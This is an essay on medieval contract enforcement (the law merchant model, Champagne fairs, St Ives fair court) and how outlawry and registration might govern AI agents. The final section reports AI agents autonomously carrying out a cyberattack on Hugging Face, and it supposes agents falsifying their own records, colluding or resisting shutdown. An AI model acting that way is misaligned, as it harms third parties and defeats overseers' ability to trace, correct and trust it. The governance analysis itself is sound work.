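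The merchant's best protection is his expectation that the judge will demand more bribes if he pays one. He expects the judge to take all his profit every time after that, so his future trade would be worth nothing to him. His best plan after paying would be to cheat his next partner, ignore the award and leave. In the example, this would earn him 3 coins minus the 0.25 fee and the bribe, or at most 2.75. If he refuses the bribe, he loses one period's trade but keeps his future trade, worth 3 coins. He therefore refuses, and does not pay the judge's fee that period. The judge has no reason to make the threat because he would lose a fee and gain nothing.

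In general, merchants refuse bribes if:

α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ)

This condition is harder to meet than the one for an honest judge. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, honest trade under an honest judge requires a discount factor of at least about 0.73, while resisting extortion requires at least about 0.79. Merchants who trade somewhat less often might therefore trade honestly under an honest judge but be unable to resist extortion by a dishonest one.

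The judge's long relationship with each merchant restrains him. Merchants may never meet the same partner twice, but they all return to the judge. Dixit finds that this works less well if either side may soon disappear. When the judge's own costs are small, he resists extortion only if the discount factor, multiplied by both parties' chances of still being in business next period, exceeds one half. If the discount factor is 0.9 and each has an 80% chance of surviving, the product is about 0.58 and the merchant is safe. If the merchant's chance falls to 60%, the product is about 0.43 and extortion is profitable, so short-term visitors are most at risk.

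Bribes from guilty merchants are a more serious problem. A merchant who owes an unpaid award could bribe the judge to report a clean record, then cheat his next partner. In the example, he would earn 2.75 coins after the fee and could give the judge a share. Milgrom and colleagues think this is probably the hardest kind of dishonesty to deter, and they do not solve it. This is a large gap because the system depends on accurate records.

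Dixit gives a partial solution. Suppose an intermediary gives a customer a good report about a partner, who then cheats the customer. The partner may have bribed the intermediary, or may be one of the few people who cheat regardless of the consequences. The customer cannot tell which, so he must sometimes stop using the intermediary after a bad trade, even if the intermediary did nothing wrong. The fee must also be high enough for the intermediary to value a loyal customer more than a bribe, but low enough for customers to prefer honest trade to cheating. Sometimes no fee meets both requirements, and private intermediation fails.

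Competition may weaken an intermediary's reason to protect his reputation. If the work is very profitable, rivals will fight for it, and he may expect to be replaced soon. Dixit suggests that this may have happened in Russia in the 1990s. An intermediary also profits from distrust. Dixit cites an example from Diego Gambetta's study of the Sicilian mafia, in which a cattle breeder and a butcher who each expected the other to cheat both paid a man called Peppe a share of the deal. If such traders might have learned to trust each other, Peppe would have had reason to discourage them.

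### One meaning of cheating, fixed names and a single judge

In the 1990 game, unlike in Hadfield and Weingast's, everyone agrees on what counts as cheating, so the judge only has to establish the facts. Disagreement could weaken the penalty in the 1990 game, because the penalty depends on what merchants expect of one another. If many of them thought an award was unjust and kept trading with the man who refused to pay it, he would still have future trade to protect. Others could then trust him too, so he would lose little by refusing to pay.

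The record is also useful only if merchants cannot easily change their names. A newcomer with no history has as clean a record as a merchant who has been honest for twenty years. If a cheat in the example could take a new name for 1 coin, he would earn 3 coins by cheating, spend 1 on the name and still be better off than an honest man. A new name would have to cost at least 2 coins to remove the temptation. Almendares notes that an alias can gain a reputation, as brands and eBay sellers do. That gives its owner a reason to keep it, but only after he has invested in it.

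Everyone must also know which judge to ask. If merchants had to consult two judges with separate records, at 0.25 coins each, future trade in the example would be worth exactly 2 coins, the minimum needed to deter cheating. With three judges, it would be worth 1 coin and honest trade would collapse. Milgrom and colleagues consider it a weakness that their model does not explain how news of a merchant's dishonesty would travel between trading centres.

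### Courts that can force people to pay

States eventually took over much of the work of settling merchants' disputes. Milgrom and colleagues think the states' main contribution was to make enforcement cheaper, since merchants could already enforce contracts. A state court can seize a cheat's property, so merchants no longer need to ask about every partner. In the example, this could save each merchant up to 0.25 coins a period, less the taxes they paid to support the court.

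Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, offer a different explanation, based on which trades each kind of enforcement suits. Their model places traders around a circle, where distance can represent geography or differences in knowledge, resources or culture. Traders who are closer together meet more often and are more likely to hear how the other has behaved. No pair ever meets again, so a victim can only report the cheat to other traders or go to court.

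Other traders can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him. Courts can force him to pay damages, but their judges are outsiders and may not recognise a valid claim. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a victim has a 45% chance of proving his case and pays 1 unit to sue. He sues if the damages are 2.5 units, because he would recover 1.125 on average. If they are 1.5 units, he would recover only 0.675 on average, so he does not sue, and the cheat knows he won't.

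Courts work best for valuable deals, while community enforcement works best for smaller deals between people who hear about each other. If trade with distant partners is more valuable, each kind of enforcement covers trades that the other cannot. There may be trades in between that neither can protect. For some very valuable deals, an unreliable court cannot deter cheating by itself, but the court and the threat of losing future partners can deter it together.

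Courts can also weaken the community's punishment of cheats. Suppose a trader can gain 3 coins by cheating a neighbour in a deal too small to take to court. Without courts, he expects to lose 4 coins of future trade because some later partners will hear about it and refuse to deal with him, so he stays honest. Now suppose courts become effective for large deals with distant partners. Those partners may know that he cheated his neighbour, but they will trade with him anyway because the threat of damages will keep him honest with them. If they account for 40% of the trade he would have lost, he now expects to lose only 2.4 coins by cheating. He would cheat, so his neighbour refuses to deal with him, and the small local trade no longer takes place.

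Earlier scholars had also suggested that formal law could undermine informal cooperation. The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay, for example, argued in 1963 that insisting on legal rights could signal a lack of trust. In Masten and Prüfer's model, formal law undermines cooperation without anyone taking offence or losing trust, because traders have less reason to avoid a known cheat when a court can control him. A judge who only keeps a record does not have this effect, because the only protection he gives merchants against a cheat is the advice to avoid him.

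Masten and Prüfer use the model to explain why merchants' courts flourished and then declined. Until the late twelfth century, Europe's largest cargo ships carried less than 75 tons, and long-distance trade was mostly in valuable goods sold in a few places. Merchants could know one another well enough to punish cheats themselves. Shipbuilders then began making larger, safer and cheaper ships, which carried more kinds of goods to more ports. Merchants had more to gain from dealing with strangers, and state courts were better suited to those deals.

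This explanation does not depend on states becoming stronger or better at judging. Masten and Prüfer point out that English royal courts already heard property and criminal cases in the twelfth century but deliberately left private agreements alone. They also note that merchants in China and India kept relying on informal networks, although large empires ruled much of both regions for long periods. Asian cargo ships remained much smaller than the largest European ones.

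The comparison is suggestive, but Europe and Asia differed in many other ways, and Masten and Prüfer do not measure how the gains from distant trade changed. They also assume that traders report cheating truthfully, which rules out the threats that Barron and Guo found could destroy cooperation. In a footnote, they report finding "surprisingly thin documentary support" for the claim that fear of ostracism made merchants obey their courts. Like Greif, they suggest that an effective threat of ostracism would have left few traces, and they claim only that merchants' courts depended on the community more than state courts did.

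## What the records show about the Champagne fairs and the law merchant

Charters, tax accounts, contracts and letters demanding payment survive from the Champagne fairs. The judges in these documents were officials who could seize a debtor's goods and imprison him, although Milgrom, North and Weingast used the fairs to illustrate their model of a private judge.

The county of Champagne held six fairs a year, two each in Troyes and Provins and one each in Lagny and Bar-sur-Aube. Each fair lasted about six weeks, and after a short break the merchants met again in the next town, so the market was open for most of the year. Flemish and French traders brought cloth and wool, and Italian and Provençal merchants brought spices and luxuries. The Italians also lent and exchanged money. The fairs became the centre of European trade around 1180 and peaked in the thirteenth century. The counts of Champagne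 ruled almost independently of the king of France until 1285, when the county passed to the crown by marriage.

### Courts that could make a merchant pay

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined the evidence, much of it in documents and studies published long before, and found no private judges. The count, and later the king, appointed the fair wardens, whom Milgrom and colleagues had described as private judges. When the wardens first appear in the records, in 1174, their task was to announce a rule about weights and measures at the start of each fair. By the 1220s they held a court throughout each fair, where merchants registered contracts and creditors complained about unpaid debts. By the 1260s they could fine and imprison people and confiscate their goods.

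A Flemish cloth seller whose Italian customer failed to pay had other choices too. The count's provost judged cases from a wooden lodge that went up at each fair. At Provins the mayor's lodge stood beside it, and a charter of 1252 let foreign merchants go to the mayor if they preferred. The church also ran courts. During the first week of the autumn fair at Provins, a local priory judged every dispute in the town. Its court was known for quick judgments and low fees, and was so busy that it usually sat until midnight on its last day.

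Anyone unhappy with the wardens' decision could appeal to the ruler's high court in Troyes and, after 1285, to the Parlement of Paris, the king's court of final appeal. A Genoese merchant went to the Parlement in 1306 after the wardens rejected his claim against another Italian.

Edwards and Ogilvie argue that competition for business gave the courts a reason to judge fairly. Foreign merchants chose to use the town courts, and court fees were the towns' only regular income. But the claimant usually picks the court, so competition could also have encouraged courts to favour creditors. The merchants' choices show at least that the courts were worth using. This is a serious problem for the 1990 account, which explains how merchants could manage without a court that could force people to pay.

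The count's officers could not seize a debtor who had gone home, but his creditor could sue him in his own city, and a church court could threaten to excommunicate him. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that most debtors in the fairs' early decades also paid because a man who fled could not safely return to the best market in Europe.

Suppose a merchant owes 100 livres and earns 15 livres a year at the fairs. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, his future profits there are worth 135 livres today, so he pays. If he earned only 8 livres a year, those profits would be worth 72 livres, and he would keep the money and stay away. Merchants in the 1990 model make the same comparison. But this debtor stays away because officials might arrest him, so it doesn't matter whether other merchants know about the debt or would refuse to deal with him.

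### Why the fairs rose and fell

Edwards and Ogilvie give the counts much of the credit for the fairs' success. In 1148 a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins. Count Thibault demanded compensation for them from the regent of France, writing that such an injury threatened "nothing less than the ruin of my fairs". His successors made treaties with neighbouring princes to protect travelling merchants. They also guaranteed merchants' loans to nobles and abbeys and, unlike many medieval rulers, did not sell local traders privileges over foreigners.

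Tax receipts from five of the six fairs suggest when trade collapsed. The last row covers a slightly different five.

| Date | Tax yield (livres) |
|---|---|
| c. 1275 | 5,800 |
| 1296 | 8,383 |
| 1298–9 | 3,320 |
| c. 1310 | 1,760 |
| 1340–1 | 1,152 |

New royal taxes introduced between 1292 and 1296 may explain part of the peak, but they cannot explain the fall. Edwards and Ogilvie blame the fall on royal policy. On 2 January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested all the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. In 1294, Flemish cloth had made up two-fifths, by value, of one Sienese firm's purchases at the fairs. The crown also repeatedly made Italian merchants pay large sums for permission to trade, and in 1303 it banned exports of wool and unfinished cloth. War across Europe later made the decline permanent.

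Other historians have blamed the new sea route between Italy and Flanders for the fairs' decline. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the sea route from Venice to Bruges was about five times as long as the land route and cost more. They argue that merchants went by sea because war had made the roads dangerous. If so, better ships mattered less to this trade than Masten and Prüfer's explanation of the decline of merchants' courts suggests.

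The dates fit Edwards and Ogilvie's explanation well, but the fairs' decline is weak evidence of who enforced contracts, because merchants who relied entirely on boycotts would also have left if a king were seizing their goods.

### The wardens' ban

From about 1260, the wardens had a regular procedure for pursuing debtors who had left Champagne. The creditor paid the wardens to write to the authorities wherever the debtor was staying and ask them to seize his goods or send him back. If the authorities did nothing, the wardens wrote again. After at least three letters, the wardens could threaten to ban that town's merchants from the fairs and to seize any who came, along with their goods. The town could still explain why it had not made the debtor pay, or appeal, as Milan did in 1296.

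In 1299–1300 the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a merchant from Florence. They said he owed a merchant from Prato 1,600 livres from a deal made at the fairs. The sum was nearly half the tax that five of the fairs yielded in 1298–9. The mayor replied that he had heard the Florentine's account and that there was no debt. The wardens then threatened to ban London's merchants from the fairs, rather than other Florentines, because London's authorities had refused to act.

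The two authorities had reached opposite conclusions about whether the debt existed. Hadfield and Weingast argue that a community needs one recognised authority to settle such doubts. The wardens claimed to be that authority, but many towns did not accept this. In 1295 the wardens wrote that the customs of the fairs overrode those of every other territory. Florence kept them waiting from 1294 to 1298, and at one point said it was too busy to deal with an unpaid debt. In 1277 the Parlement of Paris imprisoned the wardens for exceeding their authority after they summoned one of the king's bailiffs to their court.

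Merchants could also get around a ban. Traders from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite one. In 1297 the Ricciardi, a firm from Lucca, reached an agreement with their creditors from Ypres that let them attend while a ban on Lucca was in force. Even so, creditors are unlikely to have paid for years of letters if the threat of a ban never worked.

The wardens could exclude a town's merchants without help from anyone outside Champagne, but to recover a debt they needed a distant court to act. That court had reason to act only if access to the fairs was worth more to the town than protecting the debtor, so the threat of exclusion would have weakened as the fairs declined.

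Ordinary merchants had a smaller part. A creditor started the process and could agree to let the debtor back in, but other traders did not have to shun him. A public-order institution classified the debtor, and officials imposed the penalty. The process was quite different from a boycott, though both deprived the wrongdoer of future trade.

Officials could also ban people who were not to blame for failing to pay. After the crown confiscated the Flemish merchants' goods in 1297, some of the merchants could no longer pay what they owed at the fairs. The authorities banned them until they paid.

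### Answering for a fellow townsman's debts

Greif has used the fairs to illustrate another arrangement, which he calls the community responsibility system. As Edwards and Ogilvie describe this system, medieval towns had courts that could use force, but local interests controlled the courts and foreigners could not expect fair treatment.

Suppose a merchant from Florence fails to pay a man from Ypres, and the Florentine court does nothing. The court in Ypres then imprisons the Florentines it finds there and seizes their property to compensate the creditor. Florence can avoid this only by giving up trade with Ypres. If that trade is valuable enough, the Florentine court has a reason to judge the foreigner's claim fairly. A merchant can then deal with a stranger without knowing his reputation, as long as he knows which town is responsible for the stranger's debts.

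Greif gives two reasons for thinking Champagne worked like this. First, he says the authorities gave up legal power over visiting merchants, who answered instead to a consul who represented their home community. Second, the wardens enforced contracts by excluding a defaulter's compatriots as well as the defaulter.

Edwards and Ogilvie reject the first claim. A charter of 1245 freed some Italian and Provençal merchants from the wardens' court but placed them directly under the count. Consuls first appear at the fairs in the 1240s, about sixty years after the fairs became important. They could judge only disputes within their own group, and the Flemish merchants never had consuls.

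Edwards and Ogilvie object that merchant communities had no part in imposing the bans. Even in the merchants' home towns, officials seem to have mattered more than guilds. In 1294 the wardens' messenger took a demand to the heads of the merchant guild in Siena, who told him to take it to the town's chief magistrate because the magistrate had more power.

Edwards and Ogilvie also found only two mentions of bans before 1260, and neither concerned an ordinary commercial debt. In 1221 the count promised to exclude Flemish merchants if the countess of Flanders failed to repay a loan. In 1242–3 the count threatened to ban the merchants of Piacenza after some Piacenzans robbed travellers on their way to the fairs.

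The most damaging objection to Greif's account of Champagne is that the fairs had flourished for about eighty years before bans became common. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, accepts an older view that the trade in goods was already declining by the 1260s. If so, the wardens began issuing bans regularly after the fairs had peaked. Edwards and Ogilvie put the peak in 1296, but under either date the bans cannot explain the fairs' rise.

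The objection that the bans were official matters less, because the system Greif describes also relies on town courts to arrest people and seize goods. The London case even supports his central idea, since the wardens tried to make a foreign court do justice by threatening merchants from its town.

Clearer evidence of shared liability comes from St Ives, an English village with one of the country's largest fairs. Sachs (2002), in *The ‘Law Merchant’ and the Fair Court of St. Ives*, describes a 1270 case in which a German merchant sued the Flemish merchants at the fair to make them pay for fourteen sacks of wool that officers of the countess of Flanders had taken from him. The court excused the communities that could show a royal charter of immunity.

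Merchants at St Ives answered for one another's debts, and many of the cases there in 1270 and 1275 arose because creditors tried to collect from a debtor's whole community. A royal statute of 1275 then protected English communities from such claims. Sachs finds no later case in which the court seized an English community's goods over one person's dispute.

### Who ran the merchants' court at St Ives

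The usual definition of the law merchant involves a much broader claim than any about the Champagne fairs. Benson (2010) defines it as a "privately produced, privately adjudicated and privately enforced" body of customary law, and says it governed almost all trade in Europe and the Middle East by the end of the eleventh century.

St Ives is a good place to test this claim because fourteen annual rolls of its fair court survive from between 1270 and 1324. No other English fair has such full court records from before the Black Death. Sachs relied mainly on 332 cases that earlier scholars had edited and translated.

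The abbot of Ramsey owned the fair under a royal grant of 1110. His men seized the goods of defendants who did not appear in court, took offenders to jail and collected fines. Even people who settled privately owed him money. The published rolls contain only one clear example of arbitration, a 1287 case in which the parties chose their own arbitrator, and the defendant still had to pay the court twelve pence.

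Benson argues that merchants obeyed such courts because they feared other merchants would shun them. Sachs finds no sign in the rolls that merchants ever organised such shunning, and notes that some defendants appear several times, so they evidently continued to trade. But the repeat appearances are weak evidence, because merchants had no reason to shun a man who had lost a case and paid.

Merchants had real power as judges. In 1311 two servants wanted to swear that a horse the court had seized belonged to their master, an abbot. Their opponent said the owner had to come in person. The court called together all the merchants at the fair, English and foreign, and they decided that the servants could swear for him.

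Sachs points out that peasants also gave judgments in the abbot's manor courts while his steward presided, so the merchants at St Ives had no special privilege and were no more self-governing than villagers. Still, merchants often decided how other merchants ought to behave, and the abbot's officers enforced their decisions. In Iceland, by contrast, private people enforced the verdicts of a public court.

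### One merchant law or many local ones

The law merchant comes up in only 11 of the 332 St Ives cases, and most of these concern procedure. Even within this one court, the rules recorded in the rolls as law merchant varied. A merchant, Gerard of Cologne, needed five people to swear with him that some casks of wine were his, while in two other cases a person claiming seized goods needed only two.

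Sachs found larger differences between towns. One concerned goods that a court had seized to make a defendant appear, and another the "God's penny", a small payment a buyer made to seal a bargain.

| Question | Place and date | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| When does the claimant get an absent defendant's goods? | St Ives, 1255 | At the end of the fair |
| | Stamford, 1281 | After a year and a day |
| | Boston, 1301 | At once, but he must hold them until the next fair before they count towards the debt |
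| Is a sale final after a God's penny? | St Ives, 1291 | Yes |
| | Preston, 12th century | No, the seller can cancel before delivery by repaying double |
| | Waterford, early 14th century | No, the buyer can withdraw for ten shillings |

Merchants disagreed about such rules. In 1315 Simon Dederic, a cloth merchant from Guisnes in northern France, sued the abbot of Ramsey and his bailiff in a royal court over cloth that the St Ives court had seized. Dederic said that the law merchant required the court to keep the cloth until the next year's fair, but the bailiff said that it required him to hand the cloth over when the fair closed. The royal judges summoned 48 merchants from four English towns to say what the custom was.

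Kadens reached similar conclusions from a wider range of evidence, including town regulations, merchants' manuals and other historians' research. Customs that look alike in outline often differ in detail. For example, under most maritime codes, a merchant owed freight after a shipwreck only on the goods that were saved, but the charge varied. One Lübeck rule set it at half the usual amount, another set it at the full amount, and a Hanseatic League rule based it on how far the ship had travelled.

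*The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (Kadens 2012) argues that a custom usually changed when people tried to move it from one place to another. The most widespread parts of commercial law came from contracts and statutes rather than custom. Merchants also had little need for a universal law, because brokers and other intermediaries helped them trade under local customs.

International merchants were also too few to impose a law of their own on everyone else at a fair. Ypres was one of the main Flemish towns that sent cloth to Champagne, yet a document of 1277, supposedly signed by all its merchants who attended the fairs, has only eleven names. These merchants sold to nobles, monasteries and local craftsmen as well as to one another, and Kadens doubts that local people would have given up their own law for one made by foreigners. But a group of eleven could easily have kept track of which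 members were honest, so the small numbers make it more plausible that merchants relied on informal reputation.

The phrase "law merchant" appears only in England, starting in the late thirteenth century, and at first it mainly meant the faster procedures available in certain courts. Kadens traces the idea of a universal merchant law largely to a dispute in seventeenth-century England over which courts should hear commercial cases. In 1622 the merchant Gerard Malynes argued that commercial law was part of the law of all nations, so commercial cases belonged in courts that used Roman law rather than English common law.

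### The best case for the older view

The St Ives rolls may be a poor guide to the most important trade. Commentary at British History Online on a set of London court rolls describes the St Ives disputes as petty, and finds the law merchant applied in much more complicated cases in London and the royal courts, including some where the common law offered no remedy. These cases suggest that merchants could sometimes use distinct commercial rules, but the courts that applied those rules belonged to the city or the king.

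The great merchants may also have avoided the English fair courts. In the thirteenth century, Flemish guilds told their members to take disputes with one another to a judge the guild elected. If a member quarrelled with an outsider, the guild pressed the two to settle. So merchants did run their own courts, and the fair rolls would miss much of what happened there. Kadens accepts this but argues that it is evidence against a universal merchant law, since each guild preferred its own rules.

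Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, separates two claims about the law merchant that critics often treat as one. In the 1960s, the lawyer Clive Schmitthoff described it as a truly international body of custom, independent of any state's law. The historian William Mitchell had made a more modest and plausible claim at the start of the century. He accepted that the rules varied and owed much to Roman law, but held that merchants had established important new legal principles, such as insurance, bills of exchange that could pass from one holder to another, and an agent's right to act for someone else.

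Dyble thinks Mitchell was wrong to treat these inventions as parts of a single system. Merchants developed them over several centuries and had not finished by the end of the Middle Ages. The best-supported part of the older view is therefore that merchants helped create much of modern commercial law. This does not show that they ever lived under a complete law of their own, or that they enforced one without rulers.

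A weaker form of the idea that reputation supported the courts is also still plausible. Edwards and Ogilvie think it very unlikely that merchants at Champagne ignored one another's reputations. In *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair*, Sachs (2012) argues that the St Ives court attracted business because it could damage a wrongdoer's reputation as well as use force. The court also relied on what people at the fair already knew, which made it quicker and more flexible than a royal court.

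This resembles the part of the 1990 model in which a judge's record warns merchants about a cheat. But the courts at St Ives and in Champagne could also seize the cheat's goods, so their records cannot show whether the warning alone would have been enough.

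## Applying the historical cases to AI agents

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests a form of outlawry for controlling AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as buying, posting or contracting, on someone's behalf or by themselves. An agent would need a registration to do business, and an authority could cancel the registration if the agent caused harm. Other agents would then have to refuse to serve the "digital outlaw" or risk penalties themselves. The paper cites Hadfield and Weingast for the idea that outlawry let medieval legal systems work without strong states.

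The proposal mainly addresses agents without an owner. An agent might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner died. If it then harmed someone, the victim would have nobody to sue. Maritime law deals with a similar problem, because ships can do great damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. Registration would similarly let a court take away an AI agent's right to trade.

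### Two ways to register an agent

Suppose a factory uses an agent to buy spare parts, and the agent gets goods on credit by sending sellers forged bank statements. Leibo and colleagues outline two designs that would handle this differently.

In the "individualist" design, each agent has a permanent identifier. Before issuing it, a registrar checks who operates the agent and what code it runs, and may demand a deposit. After the fraud, the registrar cancels the registration and keeps the deposit, and the victims can also pursue the factory. The companies that run the underlying AI models check a list of sanctioned agents and refuse to serve this one. The system might even protect other parties from liability if they seize the agent's assets, to encourage them to do so. Similar agents that had done nothing wrong would keep operating.

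In the "relational" design, an agent can operate only within a network of approved relationships. It might need a supervisor, an employer and the acceptance of the agents it works with. After the fraud, the agent would face the heaviest penalty, but its supervisor might also lose some powers, and the factory's other agents might go on probation if they had failed to monitor the agent. Anyone who wanted to launch a new agent from the same source would have to find an organisation willing to risk accepting it.

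The individualist design is close to Icelandic outlawry. It includes penalties for helpers, which Hadfield and Weingast left out of their formal model. The relational design is closer to the fair court at St Ives, where merchants answered for the debts of their fellow townsmen. It gives people a reason to watch one another, but it can hurt the innocent. The wardens of the Champagne fairs, for example, threatened to ban London's merchants over a debt that none of them owed.

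### Keeping the same identity

An Icelandic outlaw could leave his district, but his neighbours knew his face and his relatives, and he could not take his farm with him. Larger communities needed more formal ways to identify people. In Athens, a man had to register in his father's village unit to be recognised as a citizen, and only citizens could own land. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites this as an early example of legal identity, which became necessary once people began dealing with others they did not know well.

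An operator can copy an AI agent in moments and give the copy new credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which a firm's owners set up to carry on the same business without the old firm's debts. In the law merchant model, the judge's record is useless if traders can easily take new names, and agents can do so easily unless somebody makes it difficult. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fraud, in which one person took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it from numerous fake accounts.

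It can also be hard to say which agent committed the wrong. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that people can split an agent into versions, clone it or merge it with another, and that an identity system has to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. A court that outlawed an agent with a thousand copies would have to decide whether the outlawry applied to every copy.

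One remedy is to tie each agent to a person or company. Hadfield and colleagues describe a design from a workshop in August 2026 that works somewhat like a car's number plate. The agent shows an identifier that does not reveal who is behind it, but a registry can trace that person if something goes wrong. Leibo and colleagues add that operators of sanctioned agents might have to put any new agents on probation. Both ideas depend on the identifiers being genuine. Thieves may steal them. Leibo and colleagues also worry that poor people might sell proof of their identity to AI agents, so they want identities that nobody can transfer.

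Deposits could make a new identity expensive. Suppose an operator gains 500 dollars each time an agent cheats, and the registrar catches one cheat in four. An operator who forfeits the deposit when caught loses a quarter of it per cheat on average, so the deposit must exceed 2,000 dollars to make cheating unprofitable. If a thousand copies share one deposit and all cheat on the same day, the operator gains 500,000 dollars and loses only 2,000. A separate deposit for each copy would solve this, but an honest operator with a thousand copies would have to set aside 2 million dollars.

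*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration for AI agents. The lowest gives an agent an identifier, and the middle one offers legal protection in return for more information. The highest adds the only financial requirement, a surety bond that can pay claims against the agent. This spares small operators the cost of a bond, but the operators most likely to cheat would have good reason to stay at the lowest level.

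### Seeing what an agent has done

Icelanders and Athenians could hear of wrongs at public assemblies and trials, while the Maghribi traders had to rely on letters. AI agents can leave far more detailed records than medieval merchants did. But outsiders may not be able to see those records, and Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might be able to erase or falsify their own. They cite a theoretical model by the economist Harry Pei of communities whose members can manipulate their records. In this model, cooperation always breaks down if members stay in the market for a very long time, but it can sometimes survive if they stay for a moderate time. Although a long future normally makes a good reputation more valuable, this result suggests that giving agents permanent identities may not be enough to keep them honest.

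Other agents cannot boycott a wrongdoer if only its operator knows about the wrong, and companies do not always disclose what their agents have done. In 2026 OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human direction, and the attack was eventually traced to the company. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two other incidents that became known later. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software code, and it has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may be part of the reason.

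### What an agent has to lose

An outlawed farmer could lose his land, and a Maghribi trader who cheated risked losing years of future business. An AI agent that exists only to make one purchase has no future business to lose. An agent that runs for years might have plenty, but the profits normally go to its owner.

Hadfield and Koh consider making agents legal persons, which could sue and be sued in their own names. Such agents would need assets that a court could seize. Leibo and colleagues point to a Roman precedent, the *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner gave a slave to do business with. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. If an AI agent under the same limit had a fund of 10,000 dollars and did a million dollars' worth of damage, its victims could recover only one per cent of their losses from it.

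Losing money also may not deter an AI agent. People fear fines because they want the money for other things. An AI agent pursues the goals set by its training and instructions, which may not include keeping money or staying in operation. Many harmful acts may also be mistakes, made without weighing the penalty against the gain, as when a customer service agent gives out the wrong refund policy.

Developers could try to make agents care about their own wealth or survival, but this might make the agents more dangerous. An agent that wanted money for itself would have a reason to cheat its owner, and one that wanted to survive would have a reason to resist being switched off. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, whom Leibo and colleagues cite, are more hopeful. They argue that agents with property rights would have something to lose and could therefore be deterred,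 as people and companies are. This is plausible for an agent that needs money to complete a long-term task, but much less so for one that will finish its work within hours.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar doubt. People obey rules partly out of moral commitment, emotion and concern for their reputation, and AI systems may have no reliable equivalent. The paper's system therefore relies only on explicit penalties. It publishes its rules in a form that agents can read. One program compares the agents' actions with the rules, and another imposes the penalties. In one version, an agent that keeps breaking the rules is warned, then fined, then suspended, but it can return to good standing from any stage.

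The mathematical argument for this system is that if the penalty S for breaking a rule is greater than Δu, the most that any agent can gain by breaking it, then no agent gains by breaking the rule while the others obey it. But this assumes that the monitor detects every violation. If it detects one in four, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain. The argument also assumes that the penalty reduces something the agent is trying to obtain, which is the point in doubt. And a program that detects and punishes violations is a central enforcer, more like the royal officials who took over in Iceland after 1271 than like outlawry.

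Some penalties work even if the agent does not care about them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists several that could apply to colluding agents, including lower scores during training, the loss of software tools and restricted access to other agents. An agent that cannot reach a payment system cannot commit payment fraud, whatever its goals. Cancelling an agent's registration is therefore more promising as a way to stop a harmful agent than as a threat to deter others. The threat might still work on owners, who care about money.

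### Why other agents would refuse to deal

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer joins a boycott to preserve the public standard, and in Greif's, a merchant avoids a known cheat because keeping the cheat honest would be expensive. Neither reason easily applies to AI agents. A seller's agent loses a sale by turning away an outlawed customer, and the seller may risk little by serving one that pays in advance.

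AI agents have one advantage over medieval farmers as enforcers. A developer can decide once that thousands of agents will check a register before every sale, whereas each Icelandic farmer had to decide for himself whether to turn an outlaw away in winter. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses designing AI systems to follow legal rules themselves, which it distinguishes from holding companies liable for the harm their systems do. An agent built this way might refuse to deal with an outlaw because the law required it, even against its owner's interests. But an operator who wanted the sale could use an agent without the check.

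*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a legal duty to check that an AI agent is registered. Employers already face penalties if they fail to confirm that a new employee may lawfully work in the country. If everyone who dealt with an AI agent had a similar duty, cancelling the agent's registration could work as an "off-switch". Ordinary businesses would do most of the enforcement, and the state would punish those that failed to check. This could reduce the state's work considerably, but it would not help in markets where no state can enforce the duty.

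The workshop design of August 2026 is much looser. A business may check the agent's full profile, check only that it has an identifier, or ignore its identity. This makes small transactions easier, but an outlawed agent could keep trading with businesses that did not check.

Letting others seize an outlaw's assets would give them a better reason to act, much as valuable claims did in Iceland. It could also encourage false accusations against rich agents, so the plan would probably need a safeguard like the Athenian fine for prosecutors who won too few votes.

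### Who would decide that an agent had done wrong

Iceland set up the Fifth Court because two conflicting verdicts left nobody sure whom to shun. AI agents have no court or registry that they all follow. If several companies kept their own lists of banned agents, an agent on one list could still trade with businesses that used another. Hadfield accepts that private registries could govern their own members' dealings, but argues that only public registration could cover outsiders whom an agent harms.

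A registry could also be careless or corrupt. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified the privacy policies of websites, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than those without a certificate. The law merchant model has no solution for a judge who sells clean records to cheats, and the operator of a registry of AI agents would face the same temptation.

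Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. According to Greif, a Maghribi trader could regain his standing by paying compensation. A blacklisted AI agent would need a similar way to regain its standing, or at least a way to appeal, since a mistaken entry could shut down an honest business within seconds.

### Owners, platforms and states

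The comparison with Iceland fits only in part, because several parties can usually stop an AI agent. Somebody pays for its computing power, a company may run the model behind it, and a bank or payment firm moves its money. A court can order any of these parties under its jurisdiction to act. Icelandic courts had no such officials or companies to turn to. Late medieval Champagne is a closer match, because its wardens could control access to the fairs but needed help from other authorities to reach a debtor abroad.

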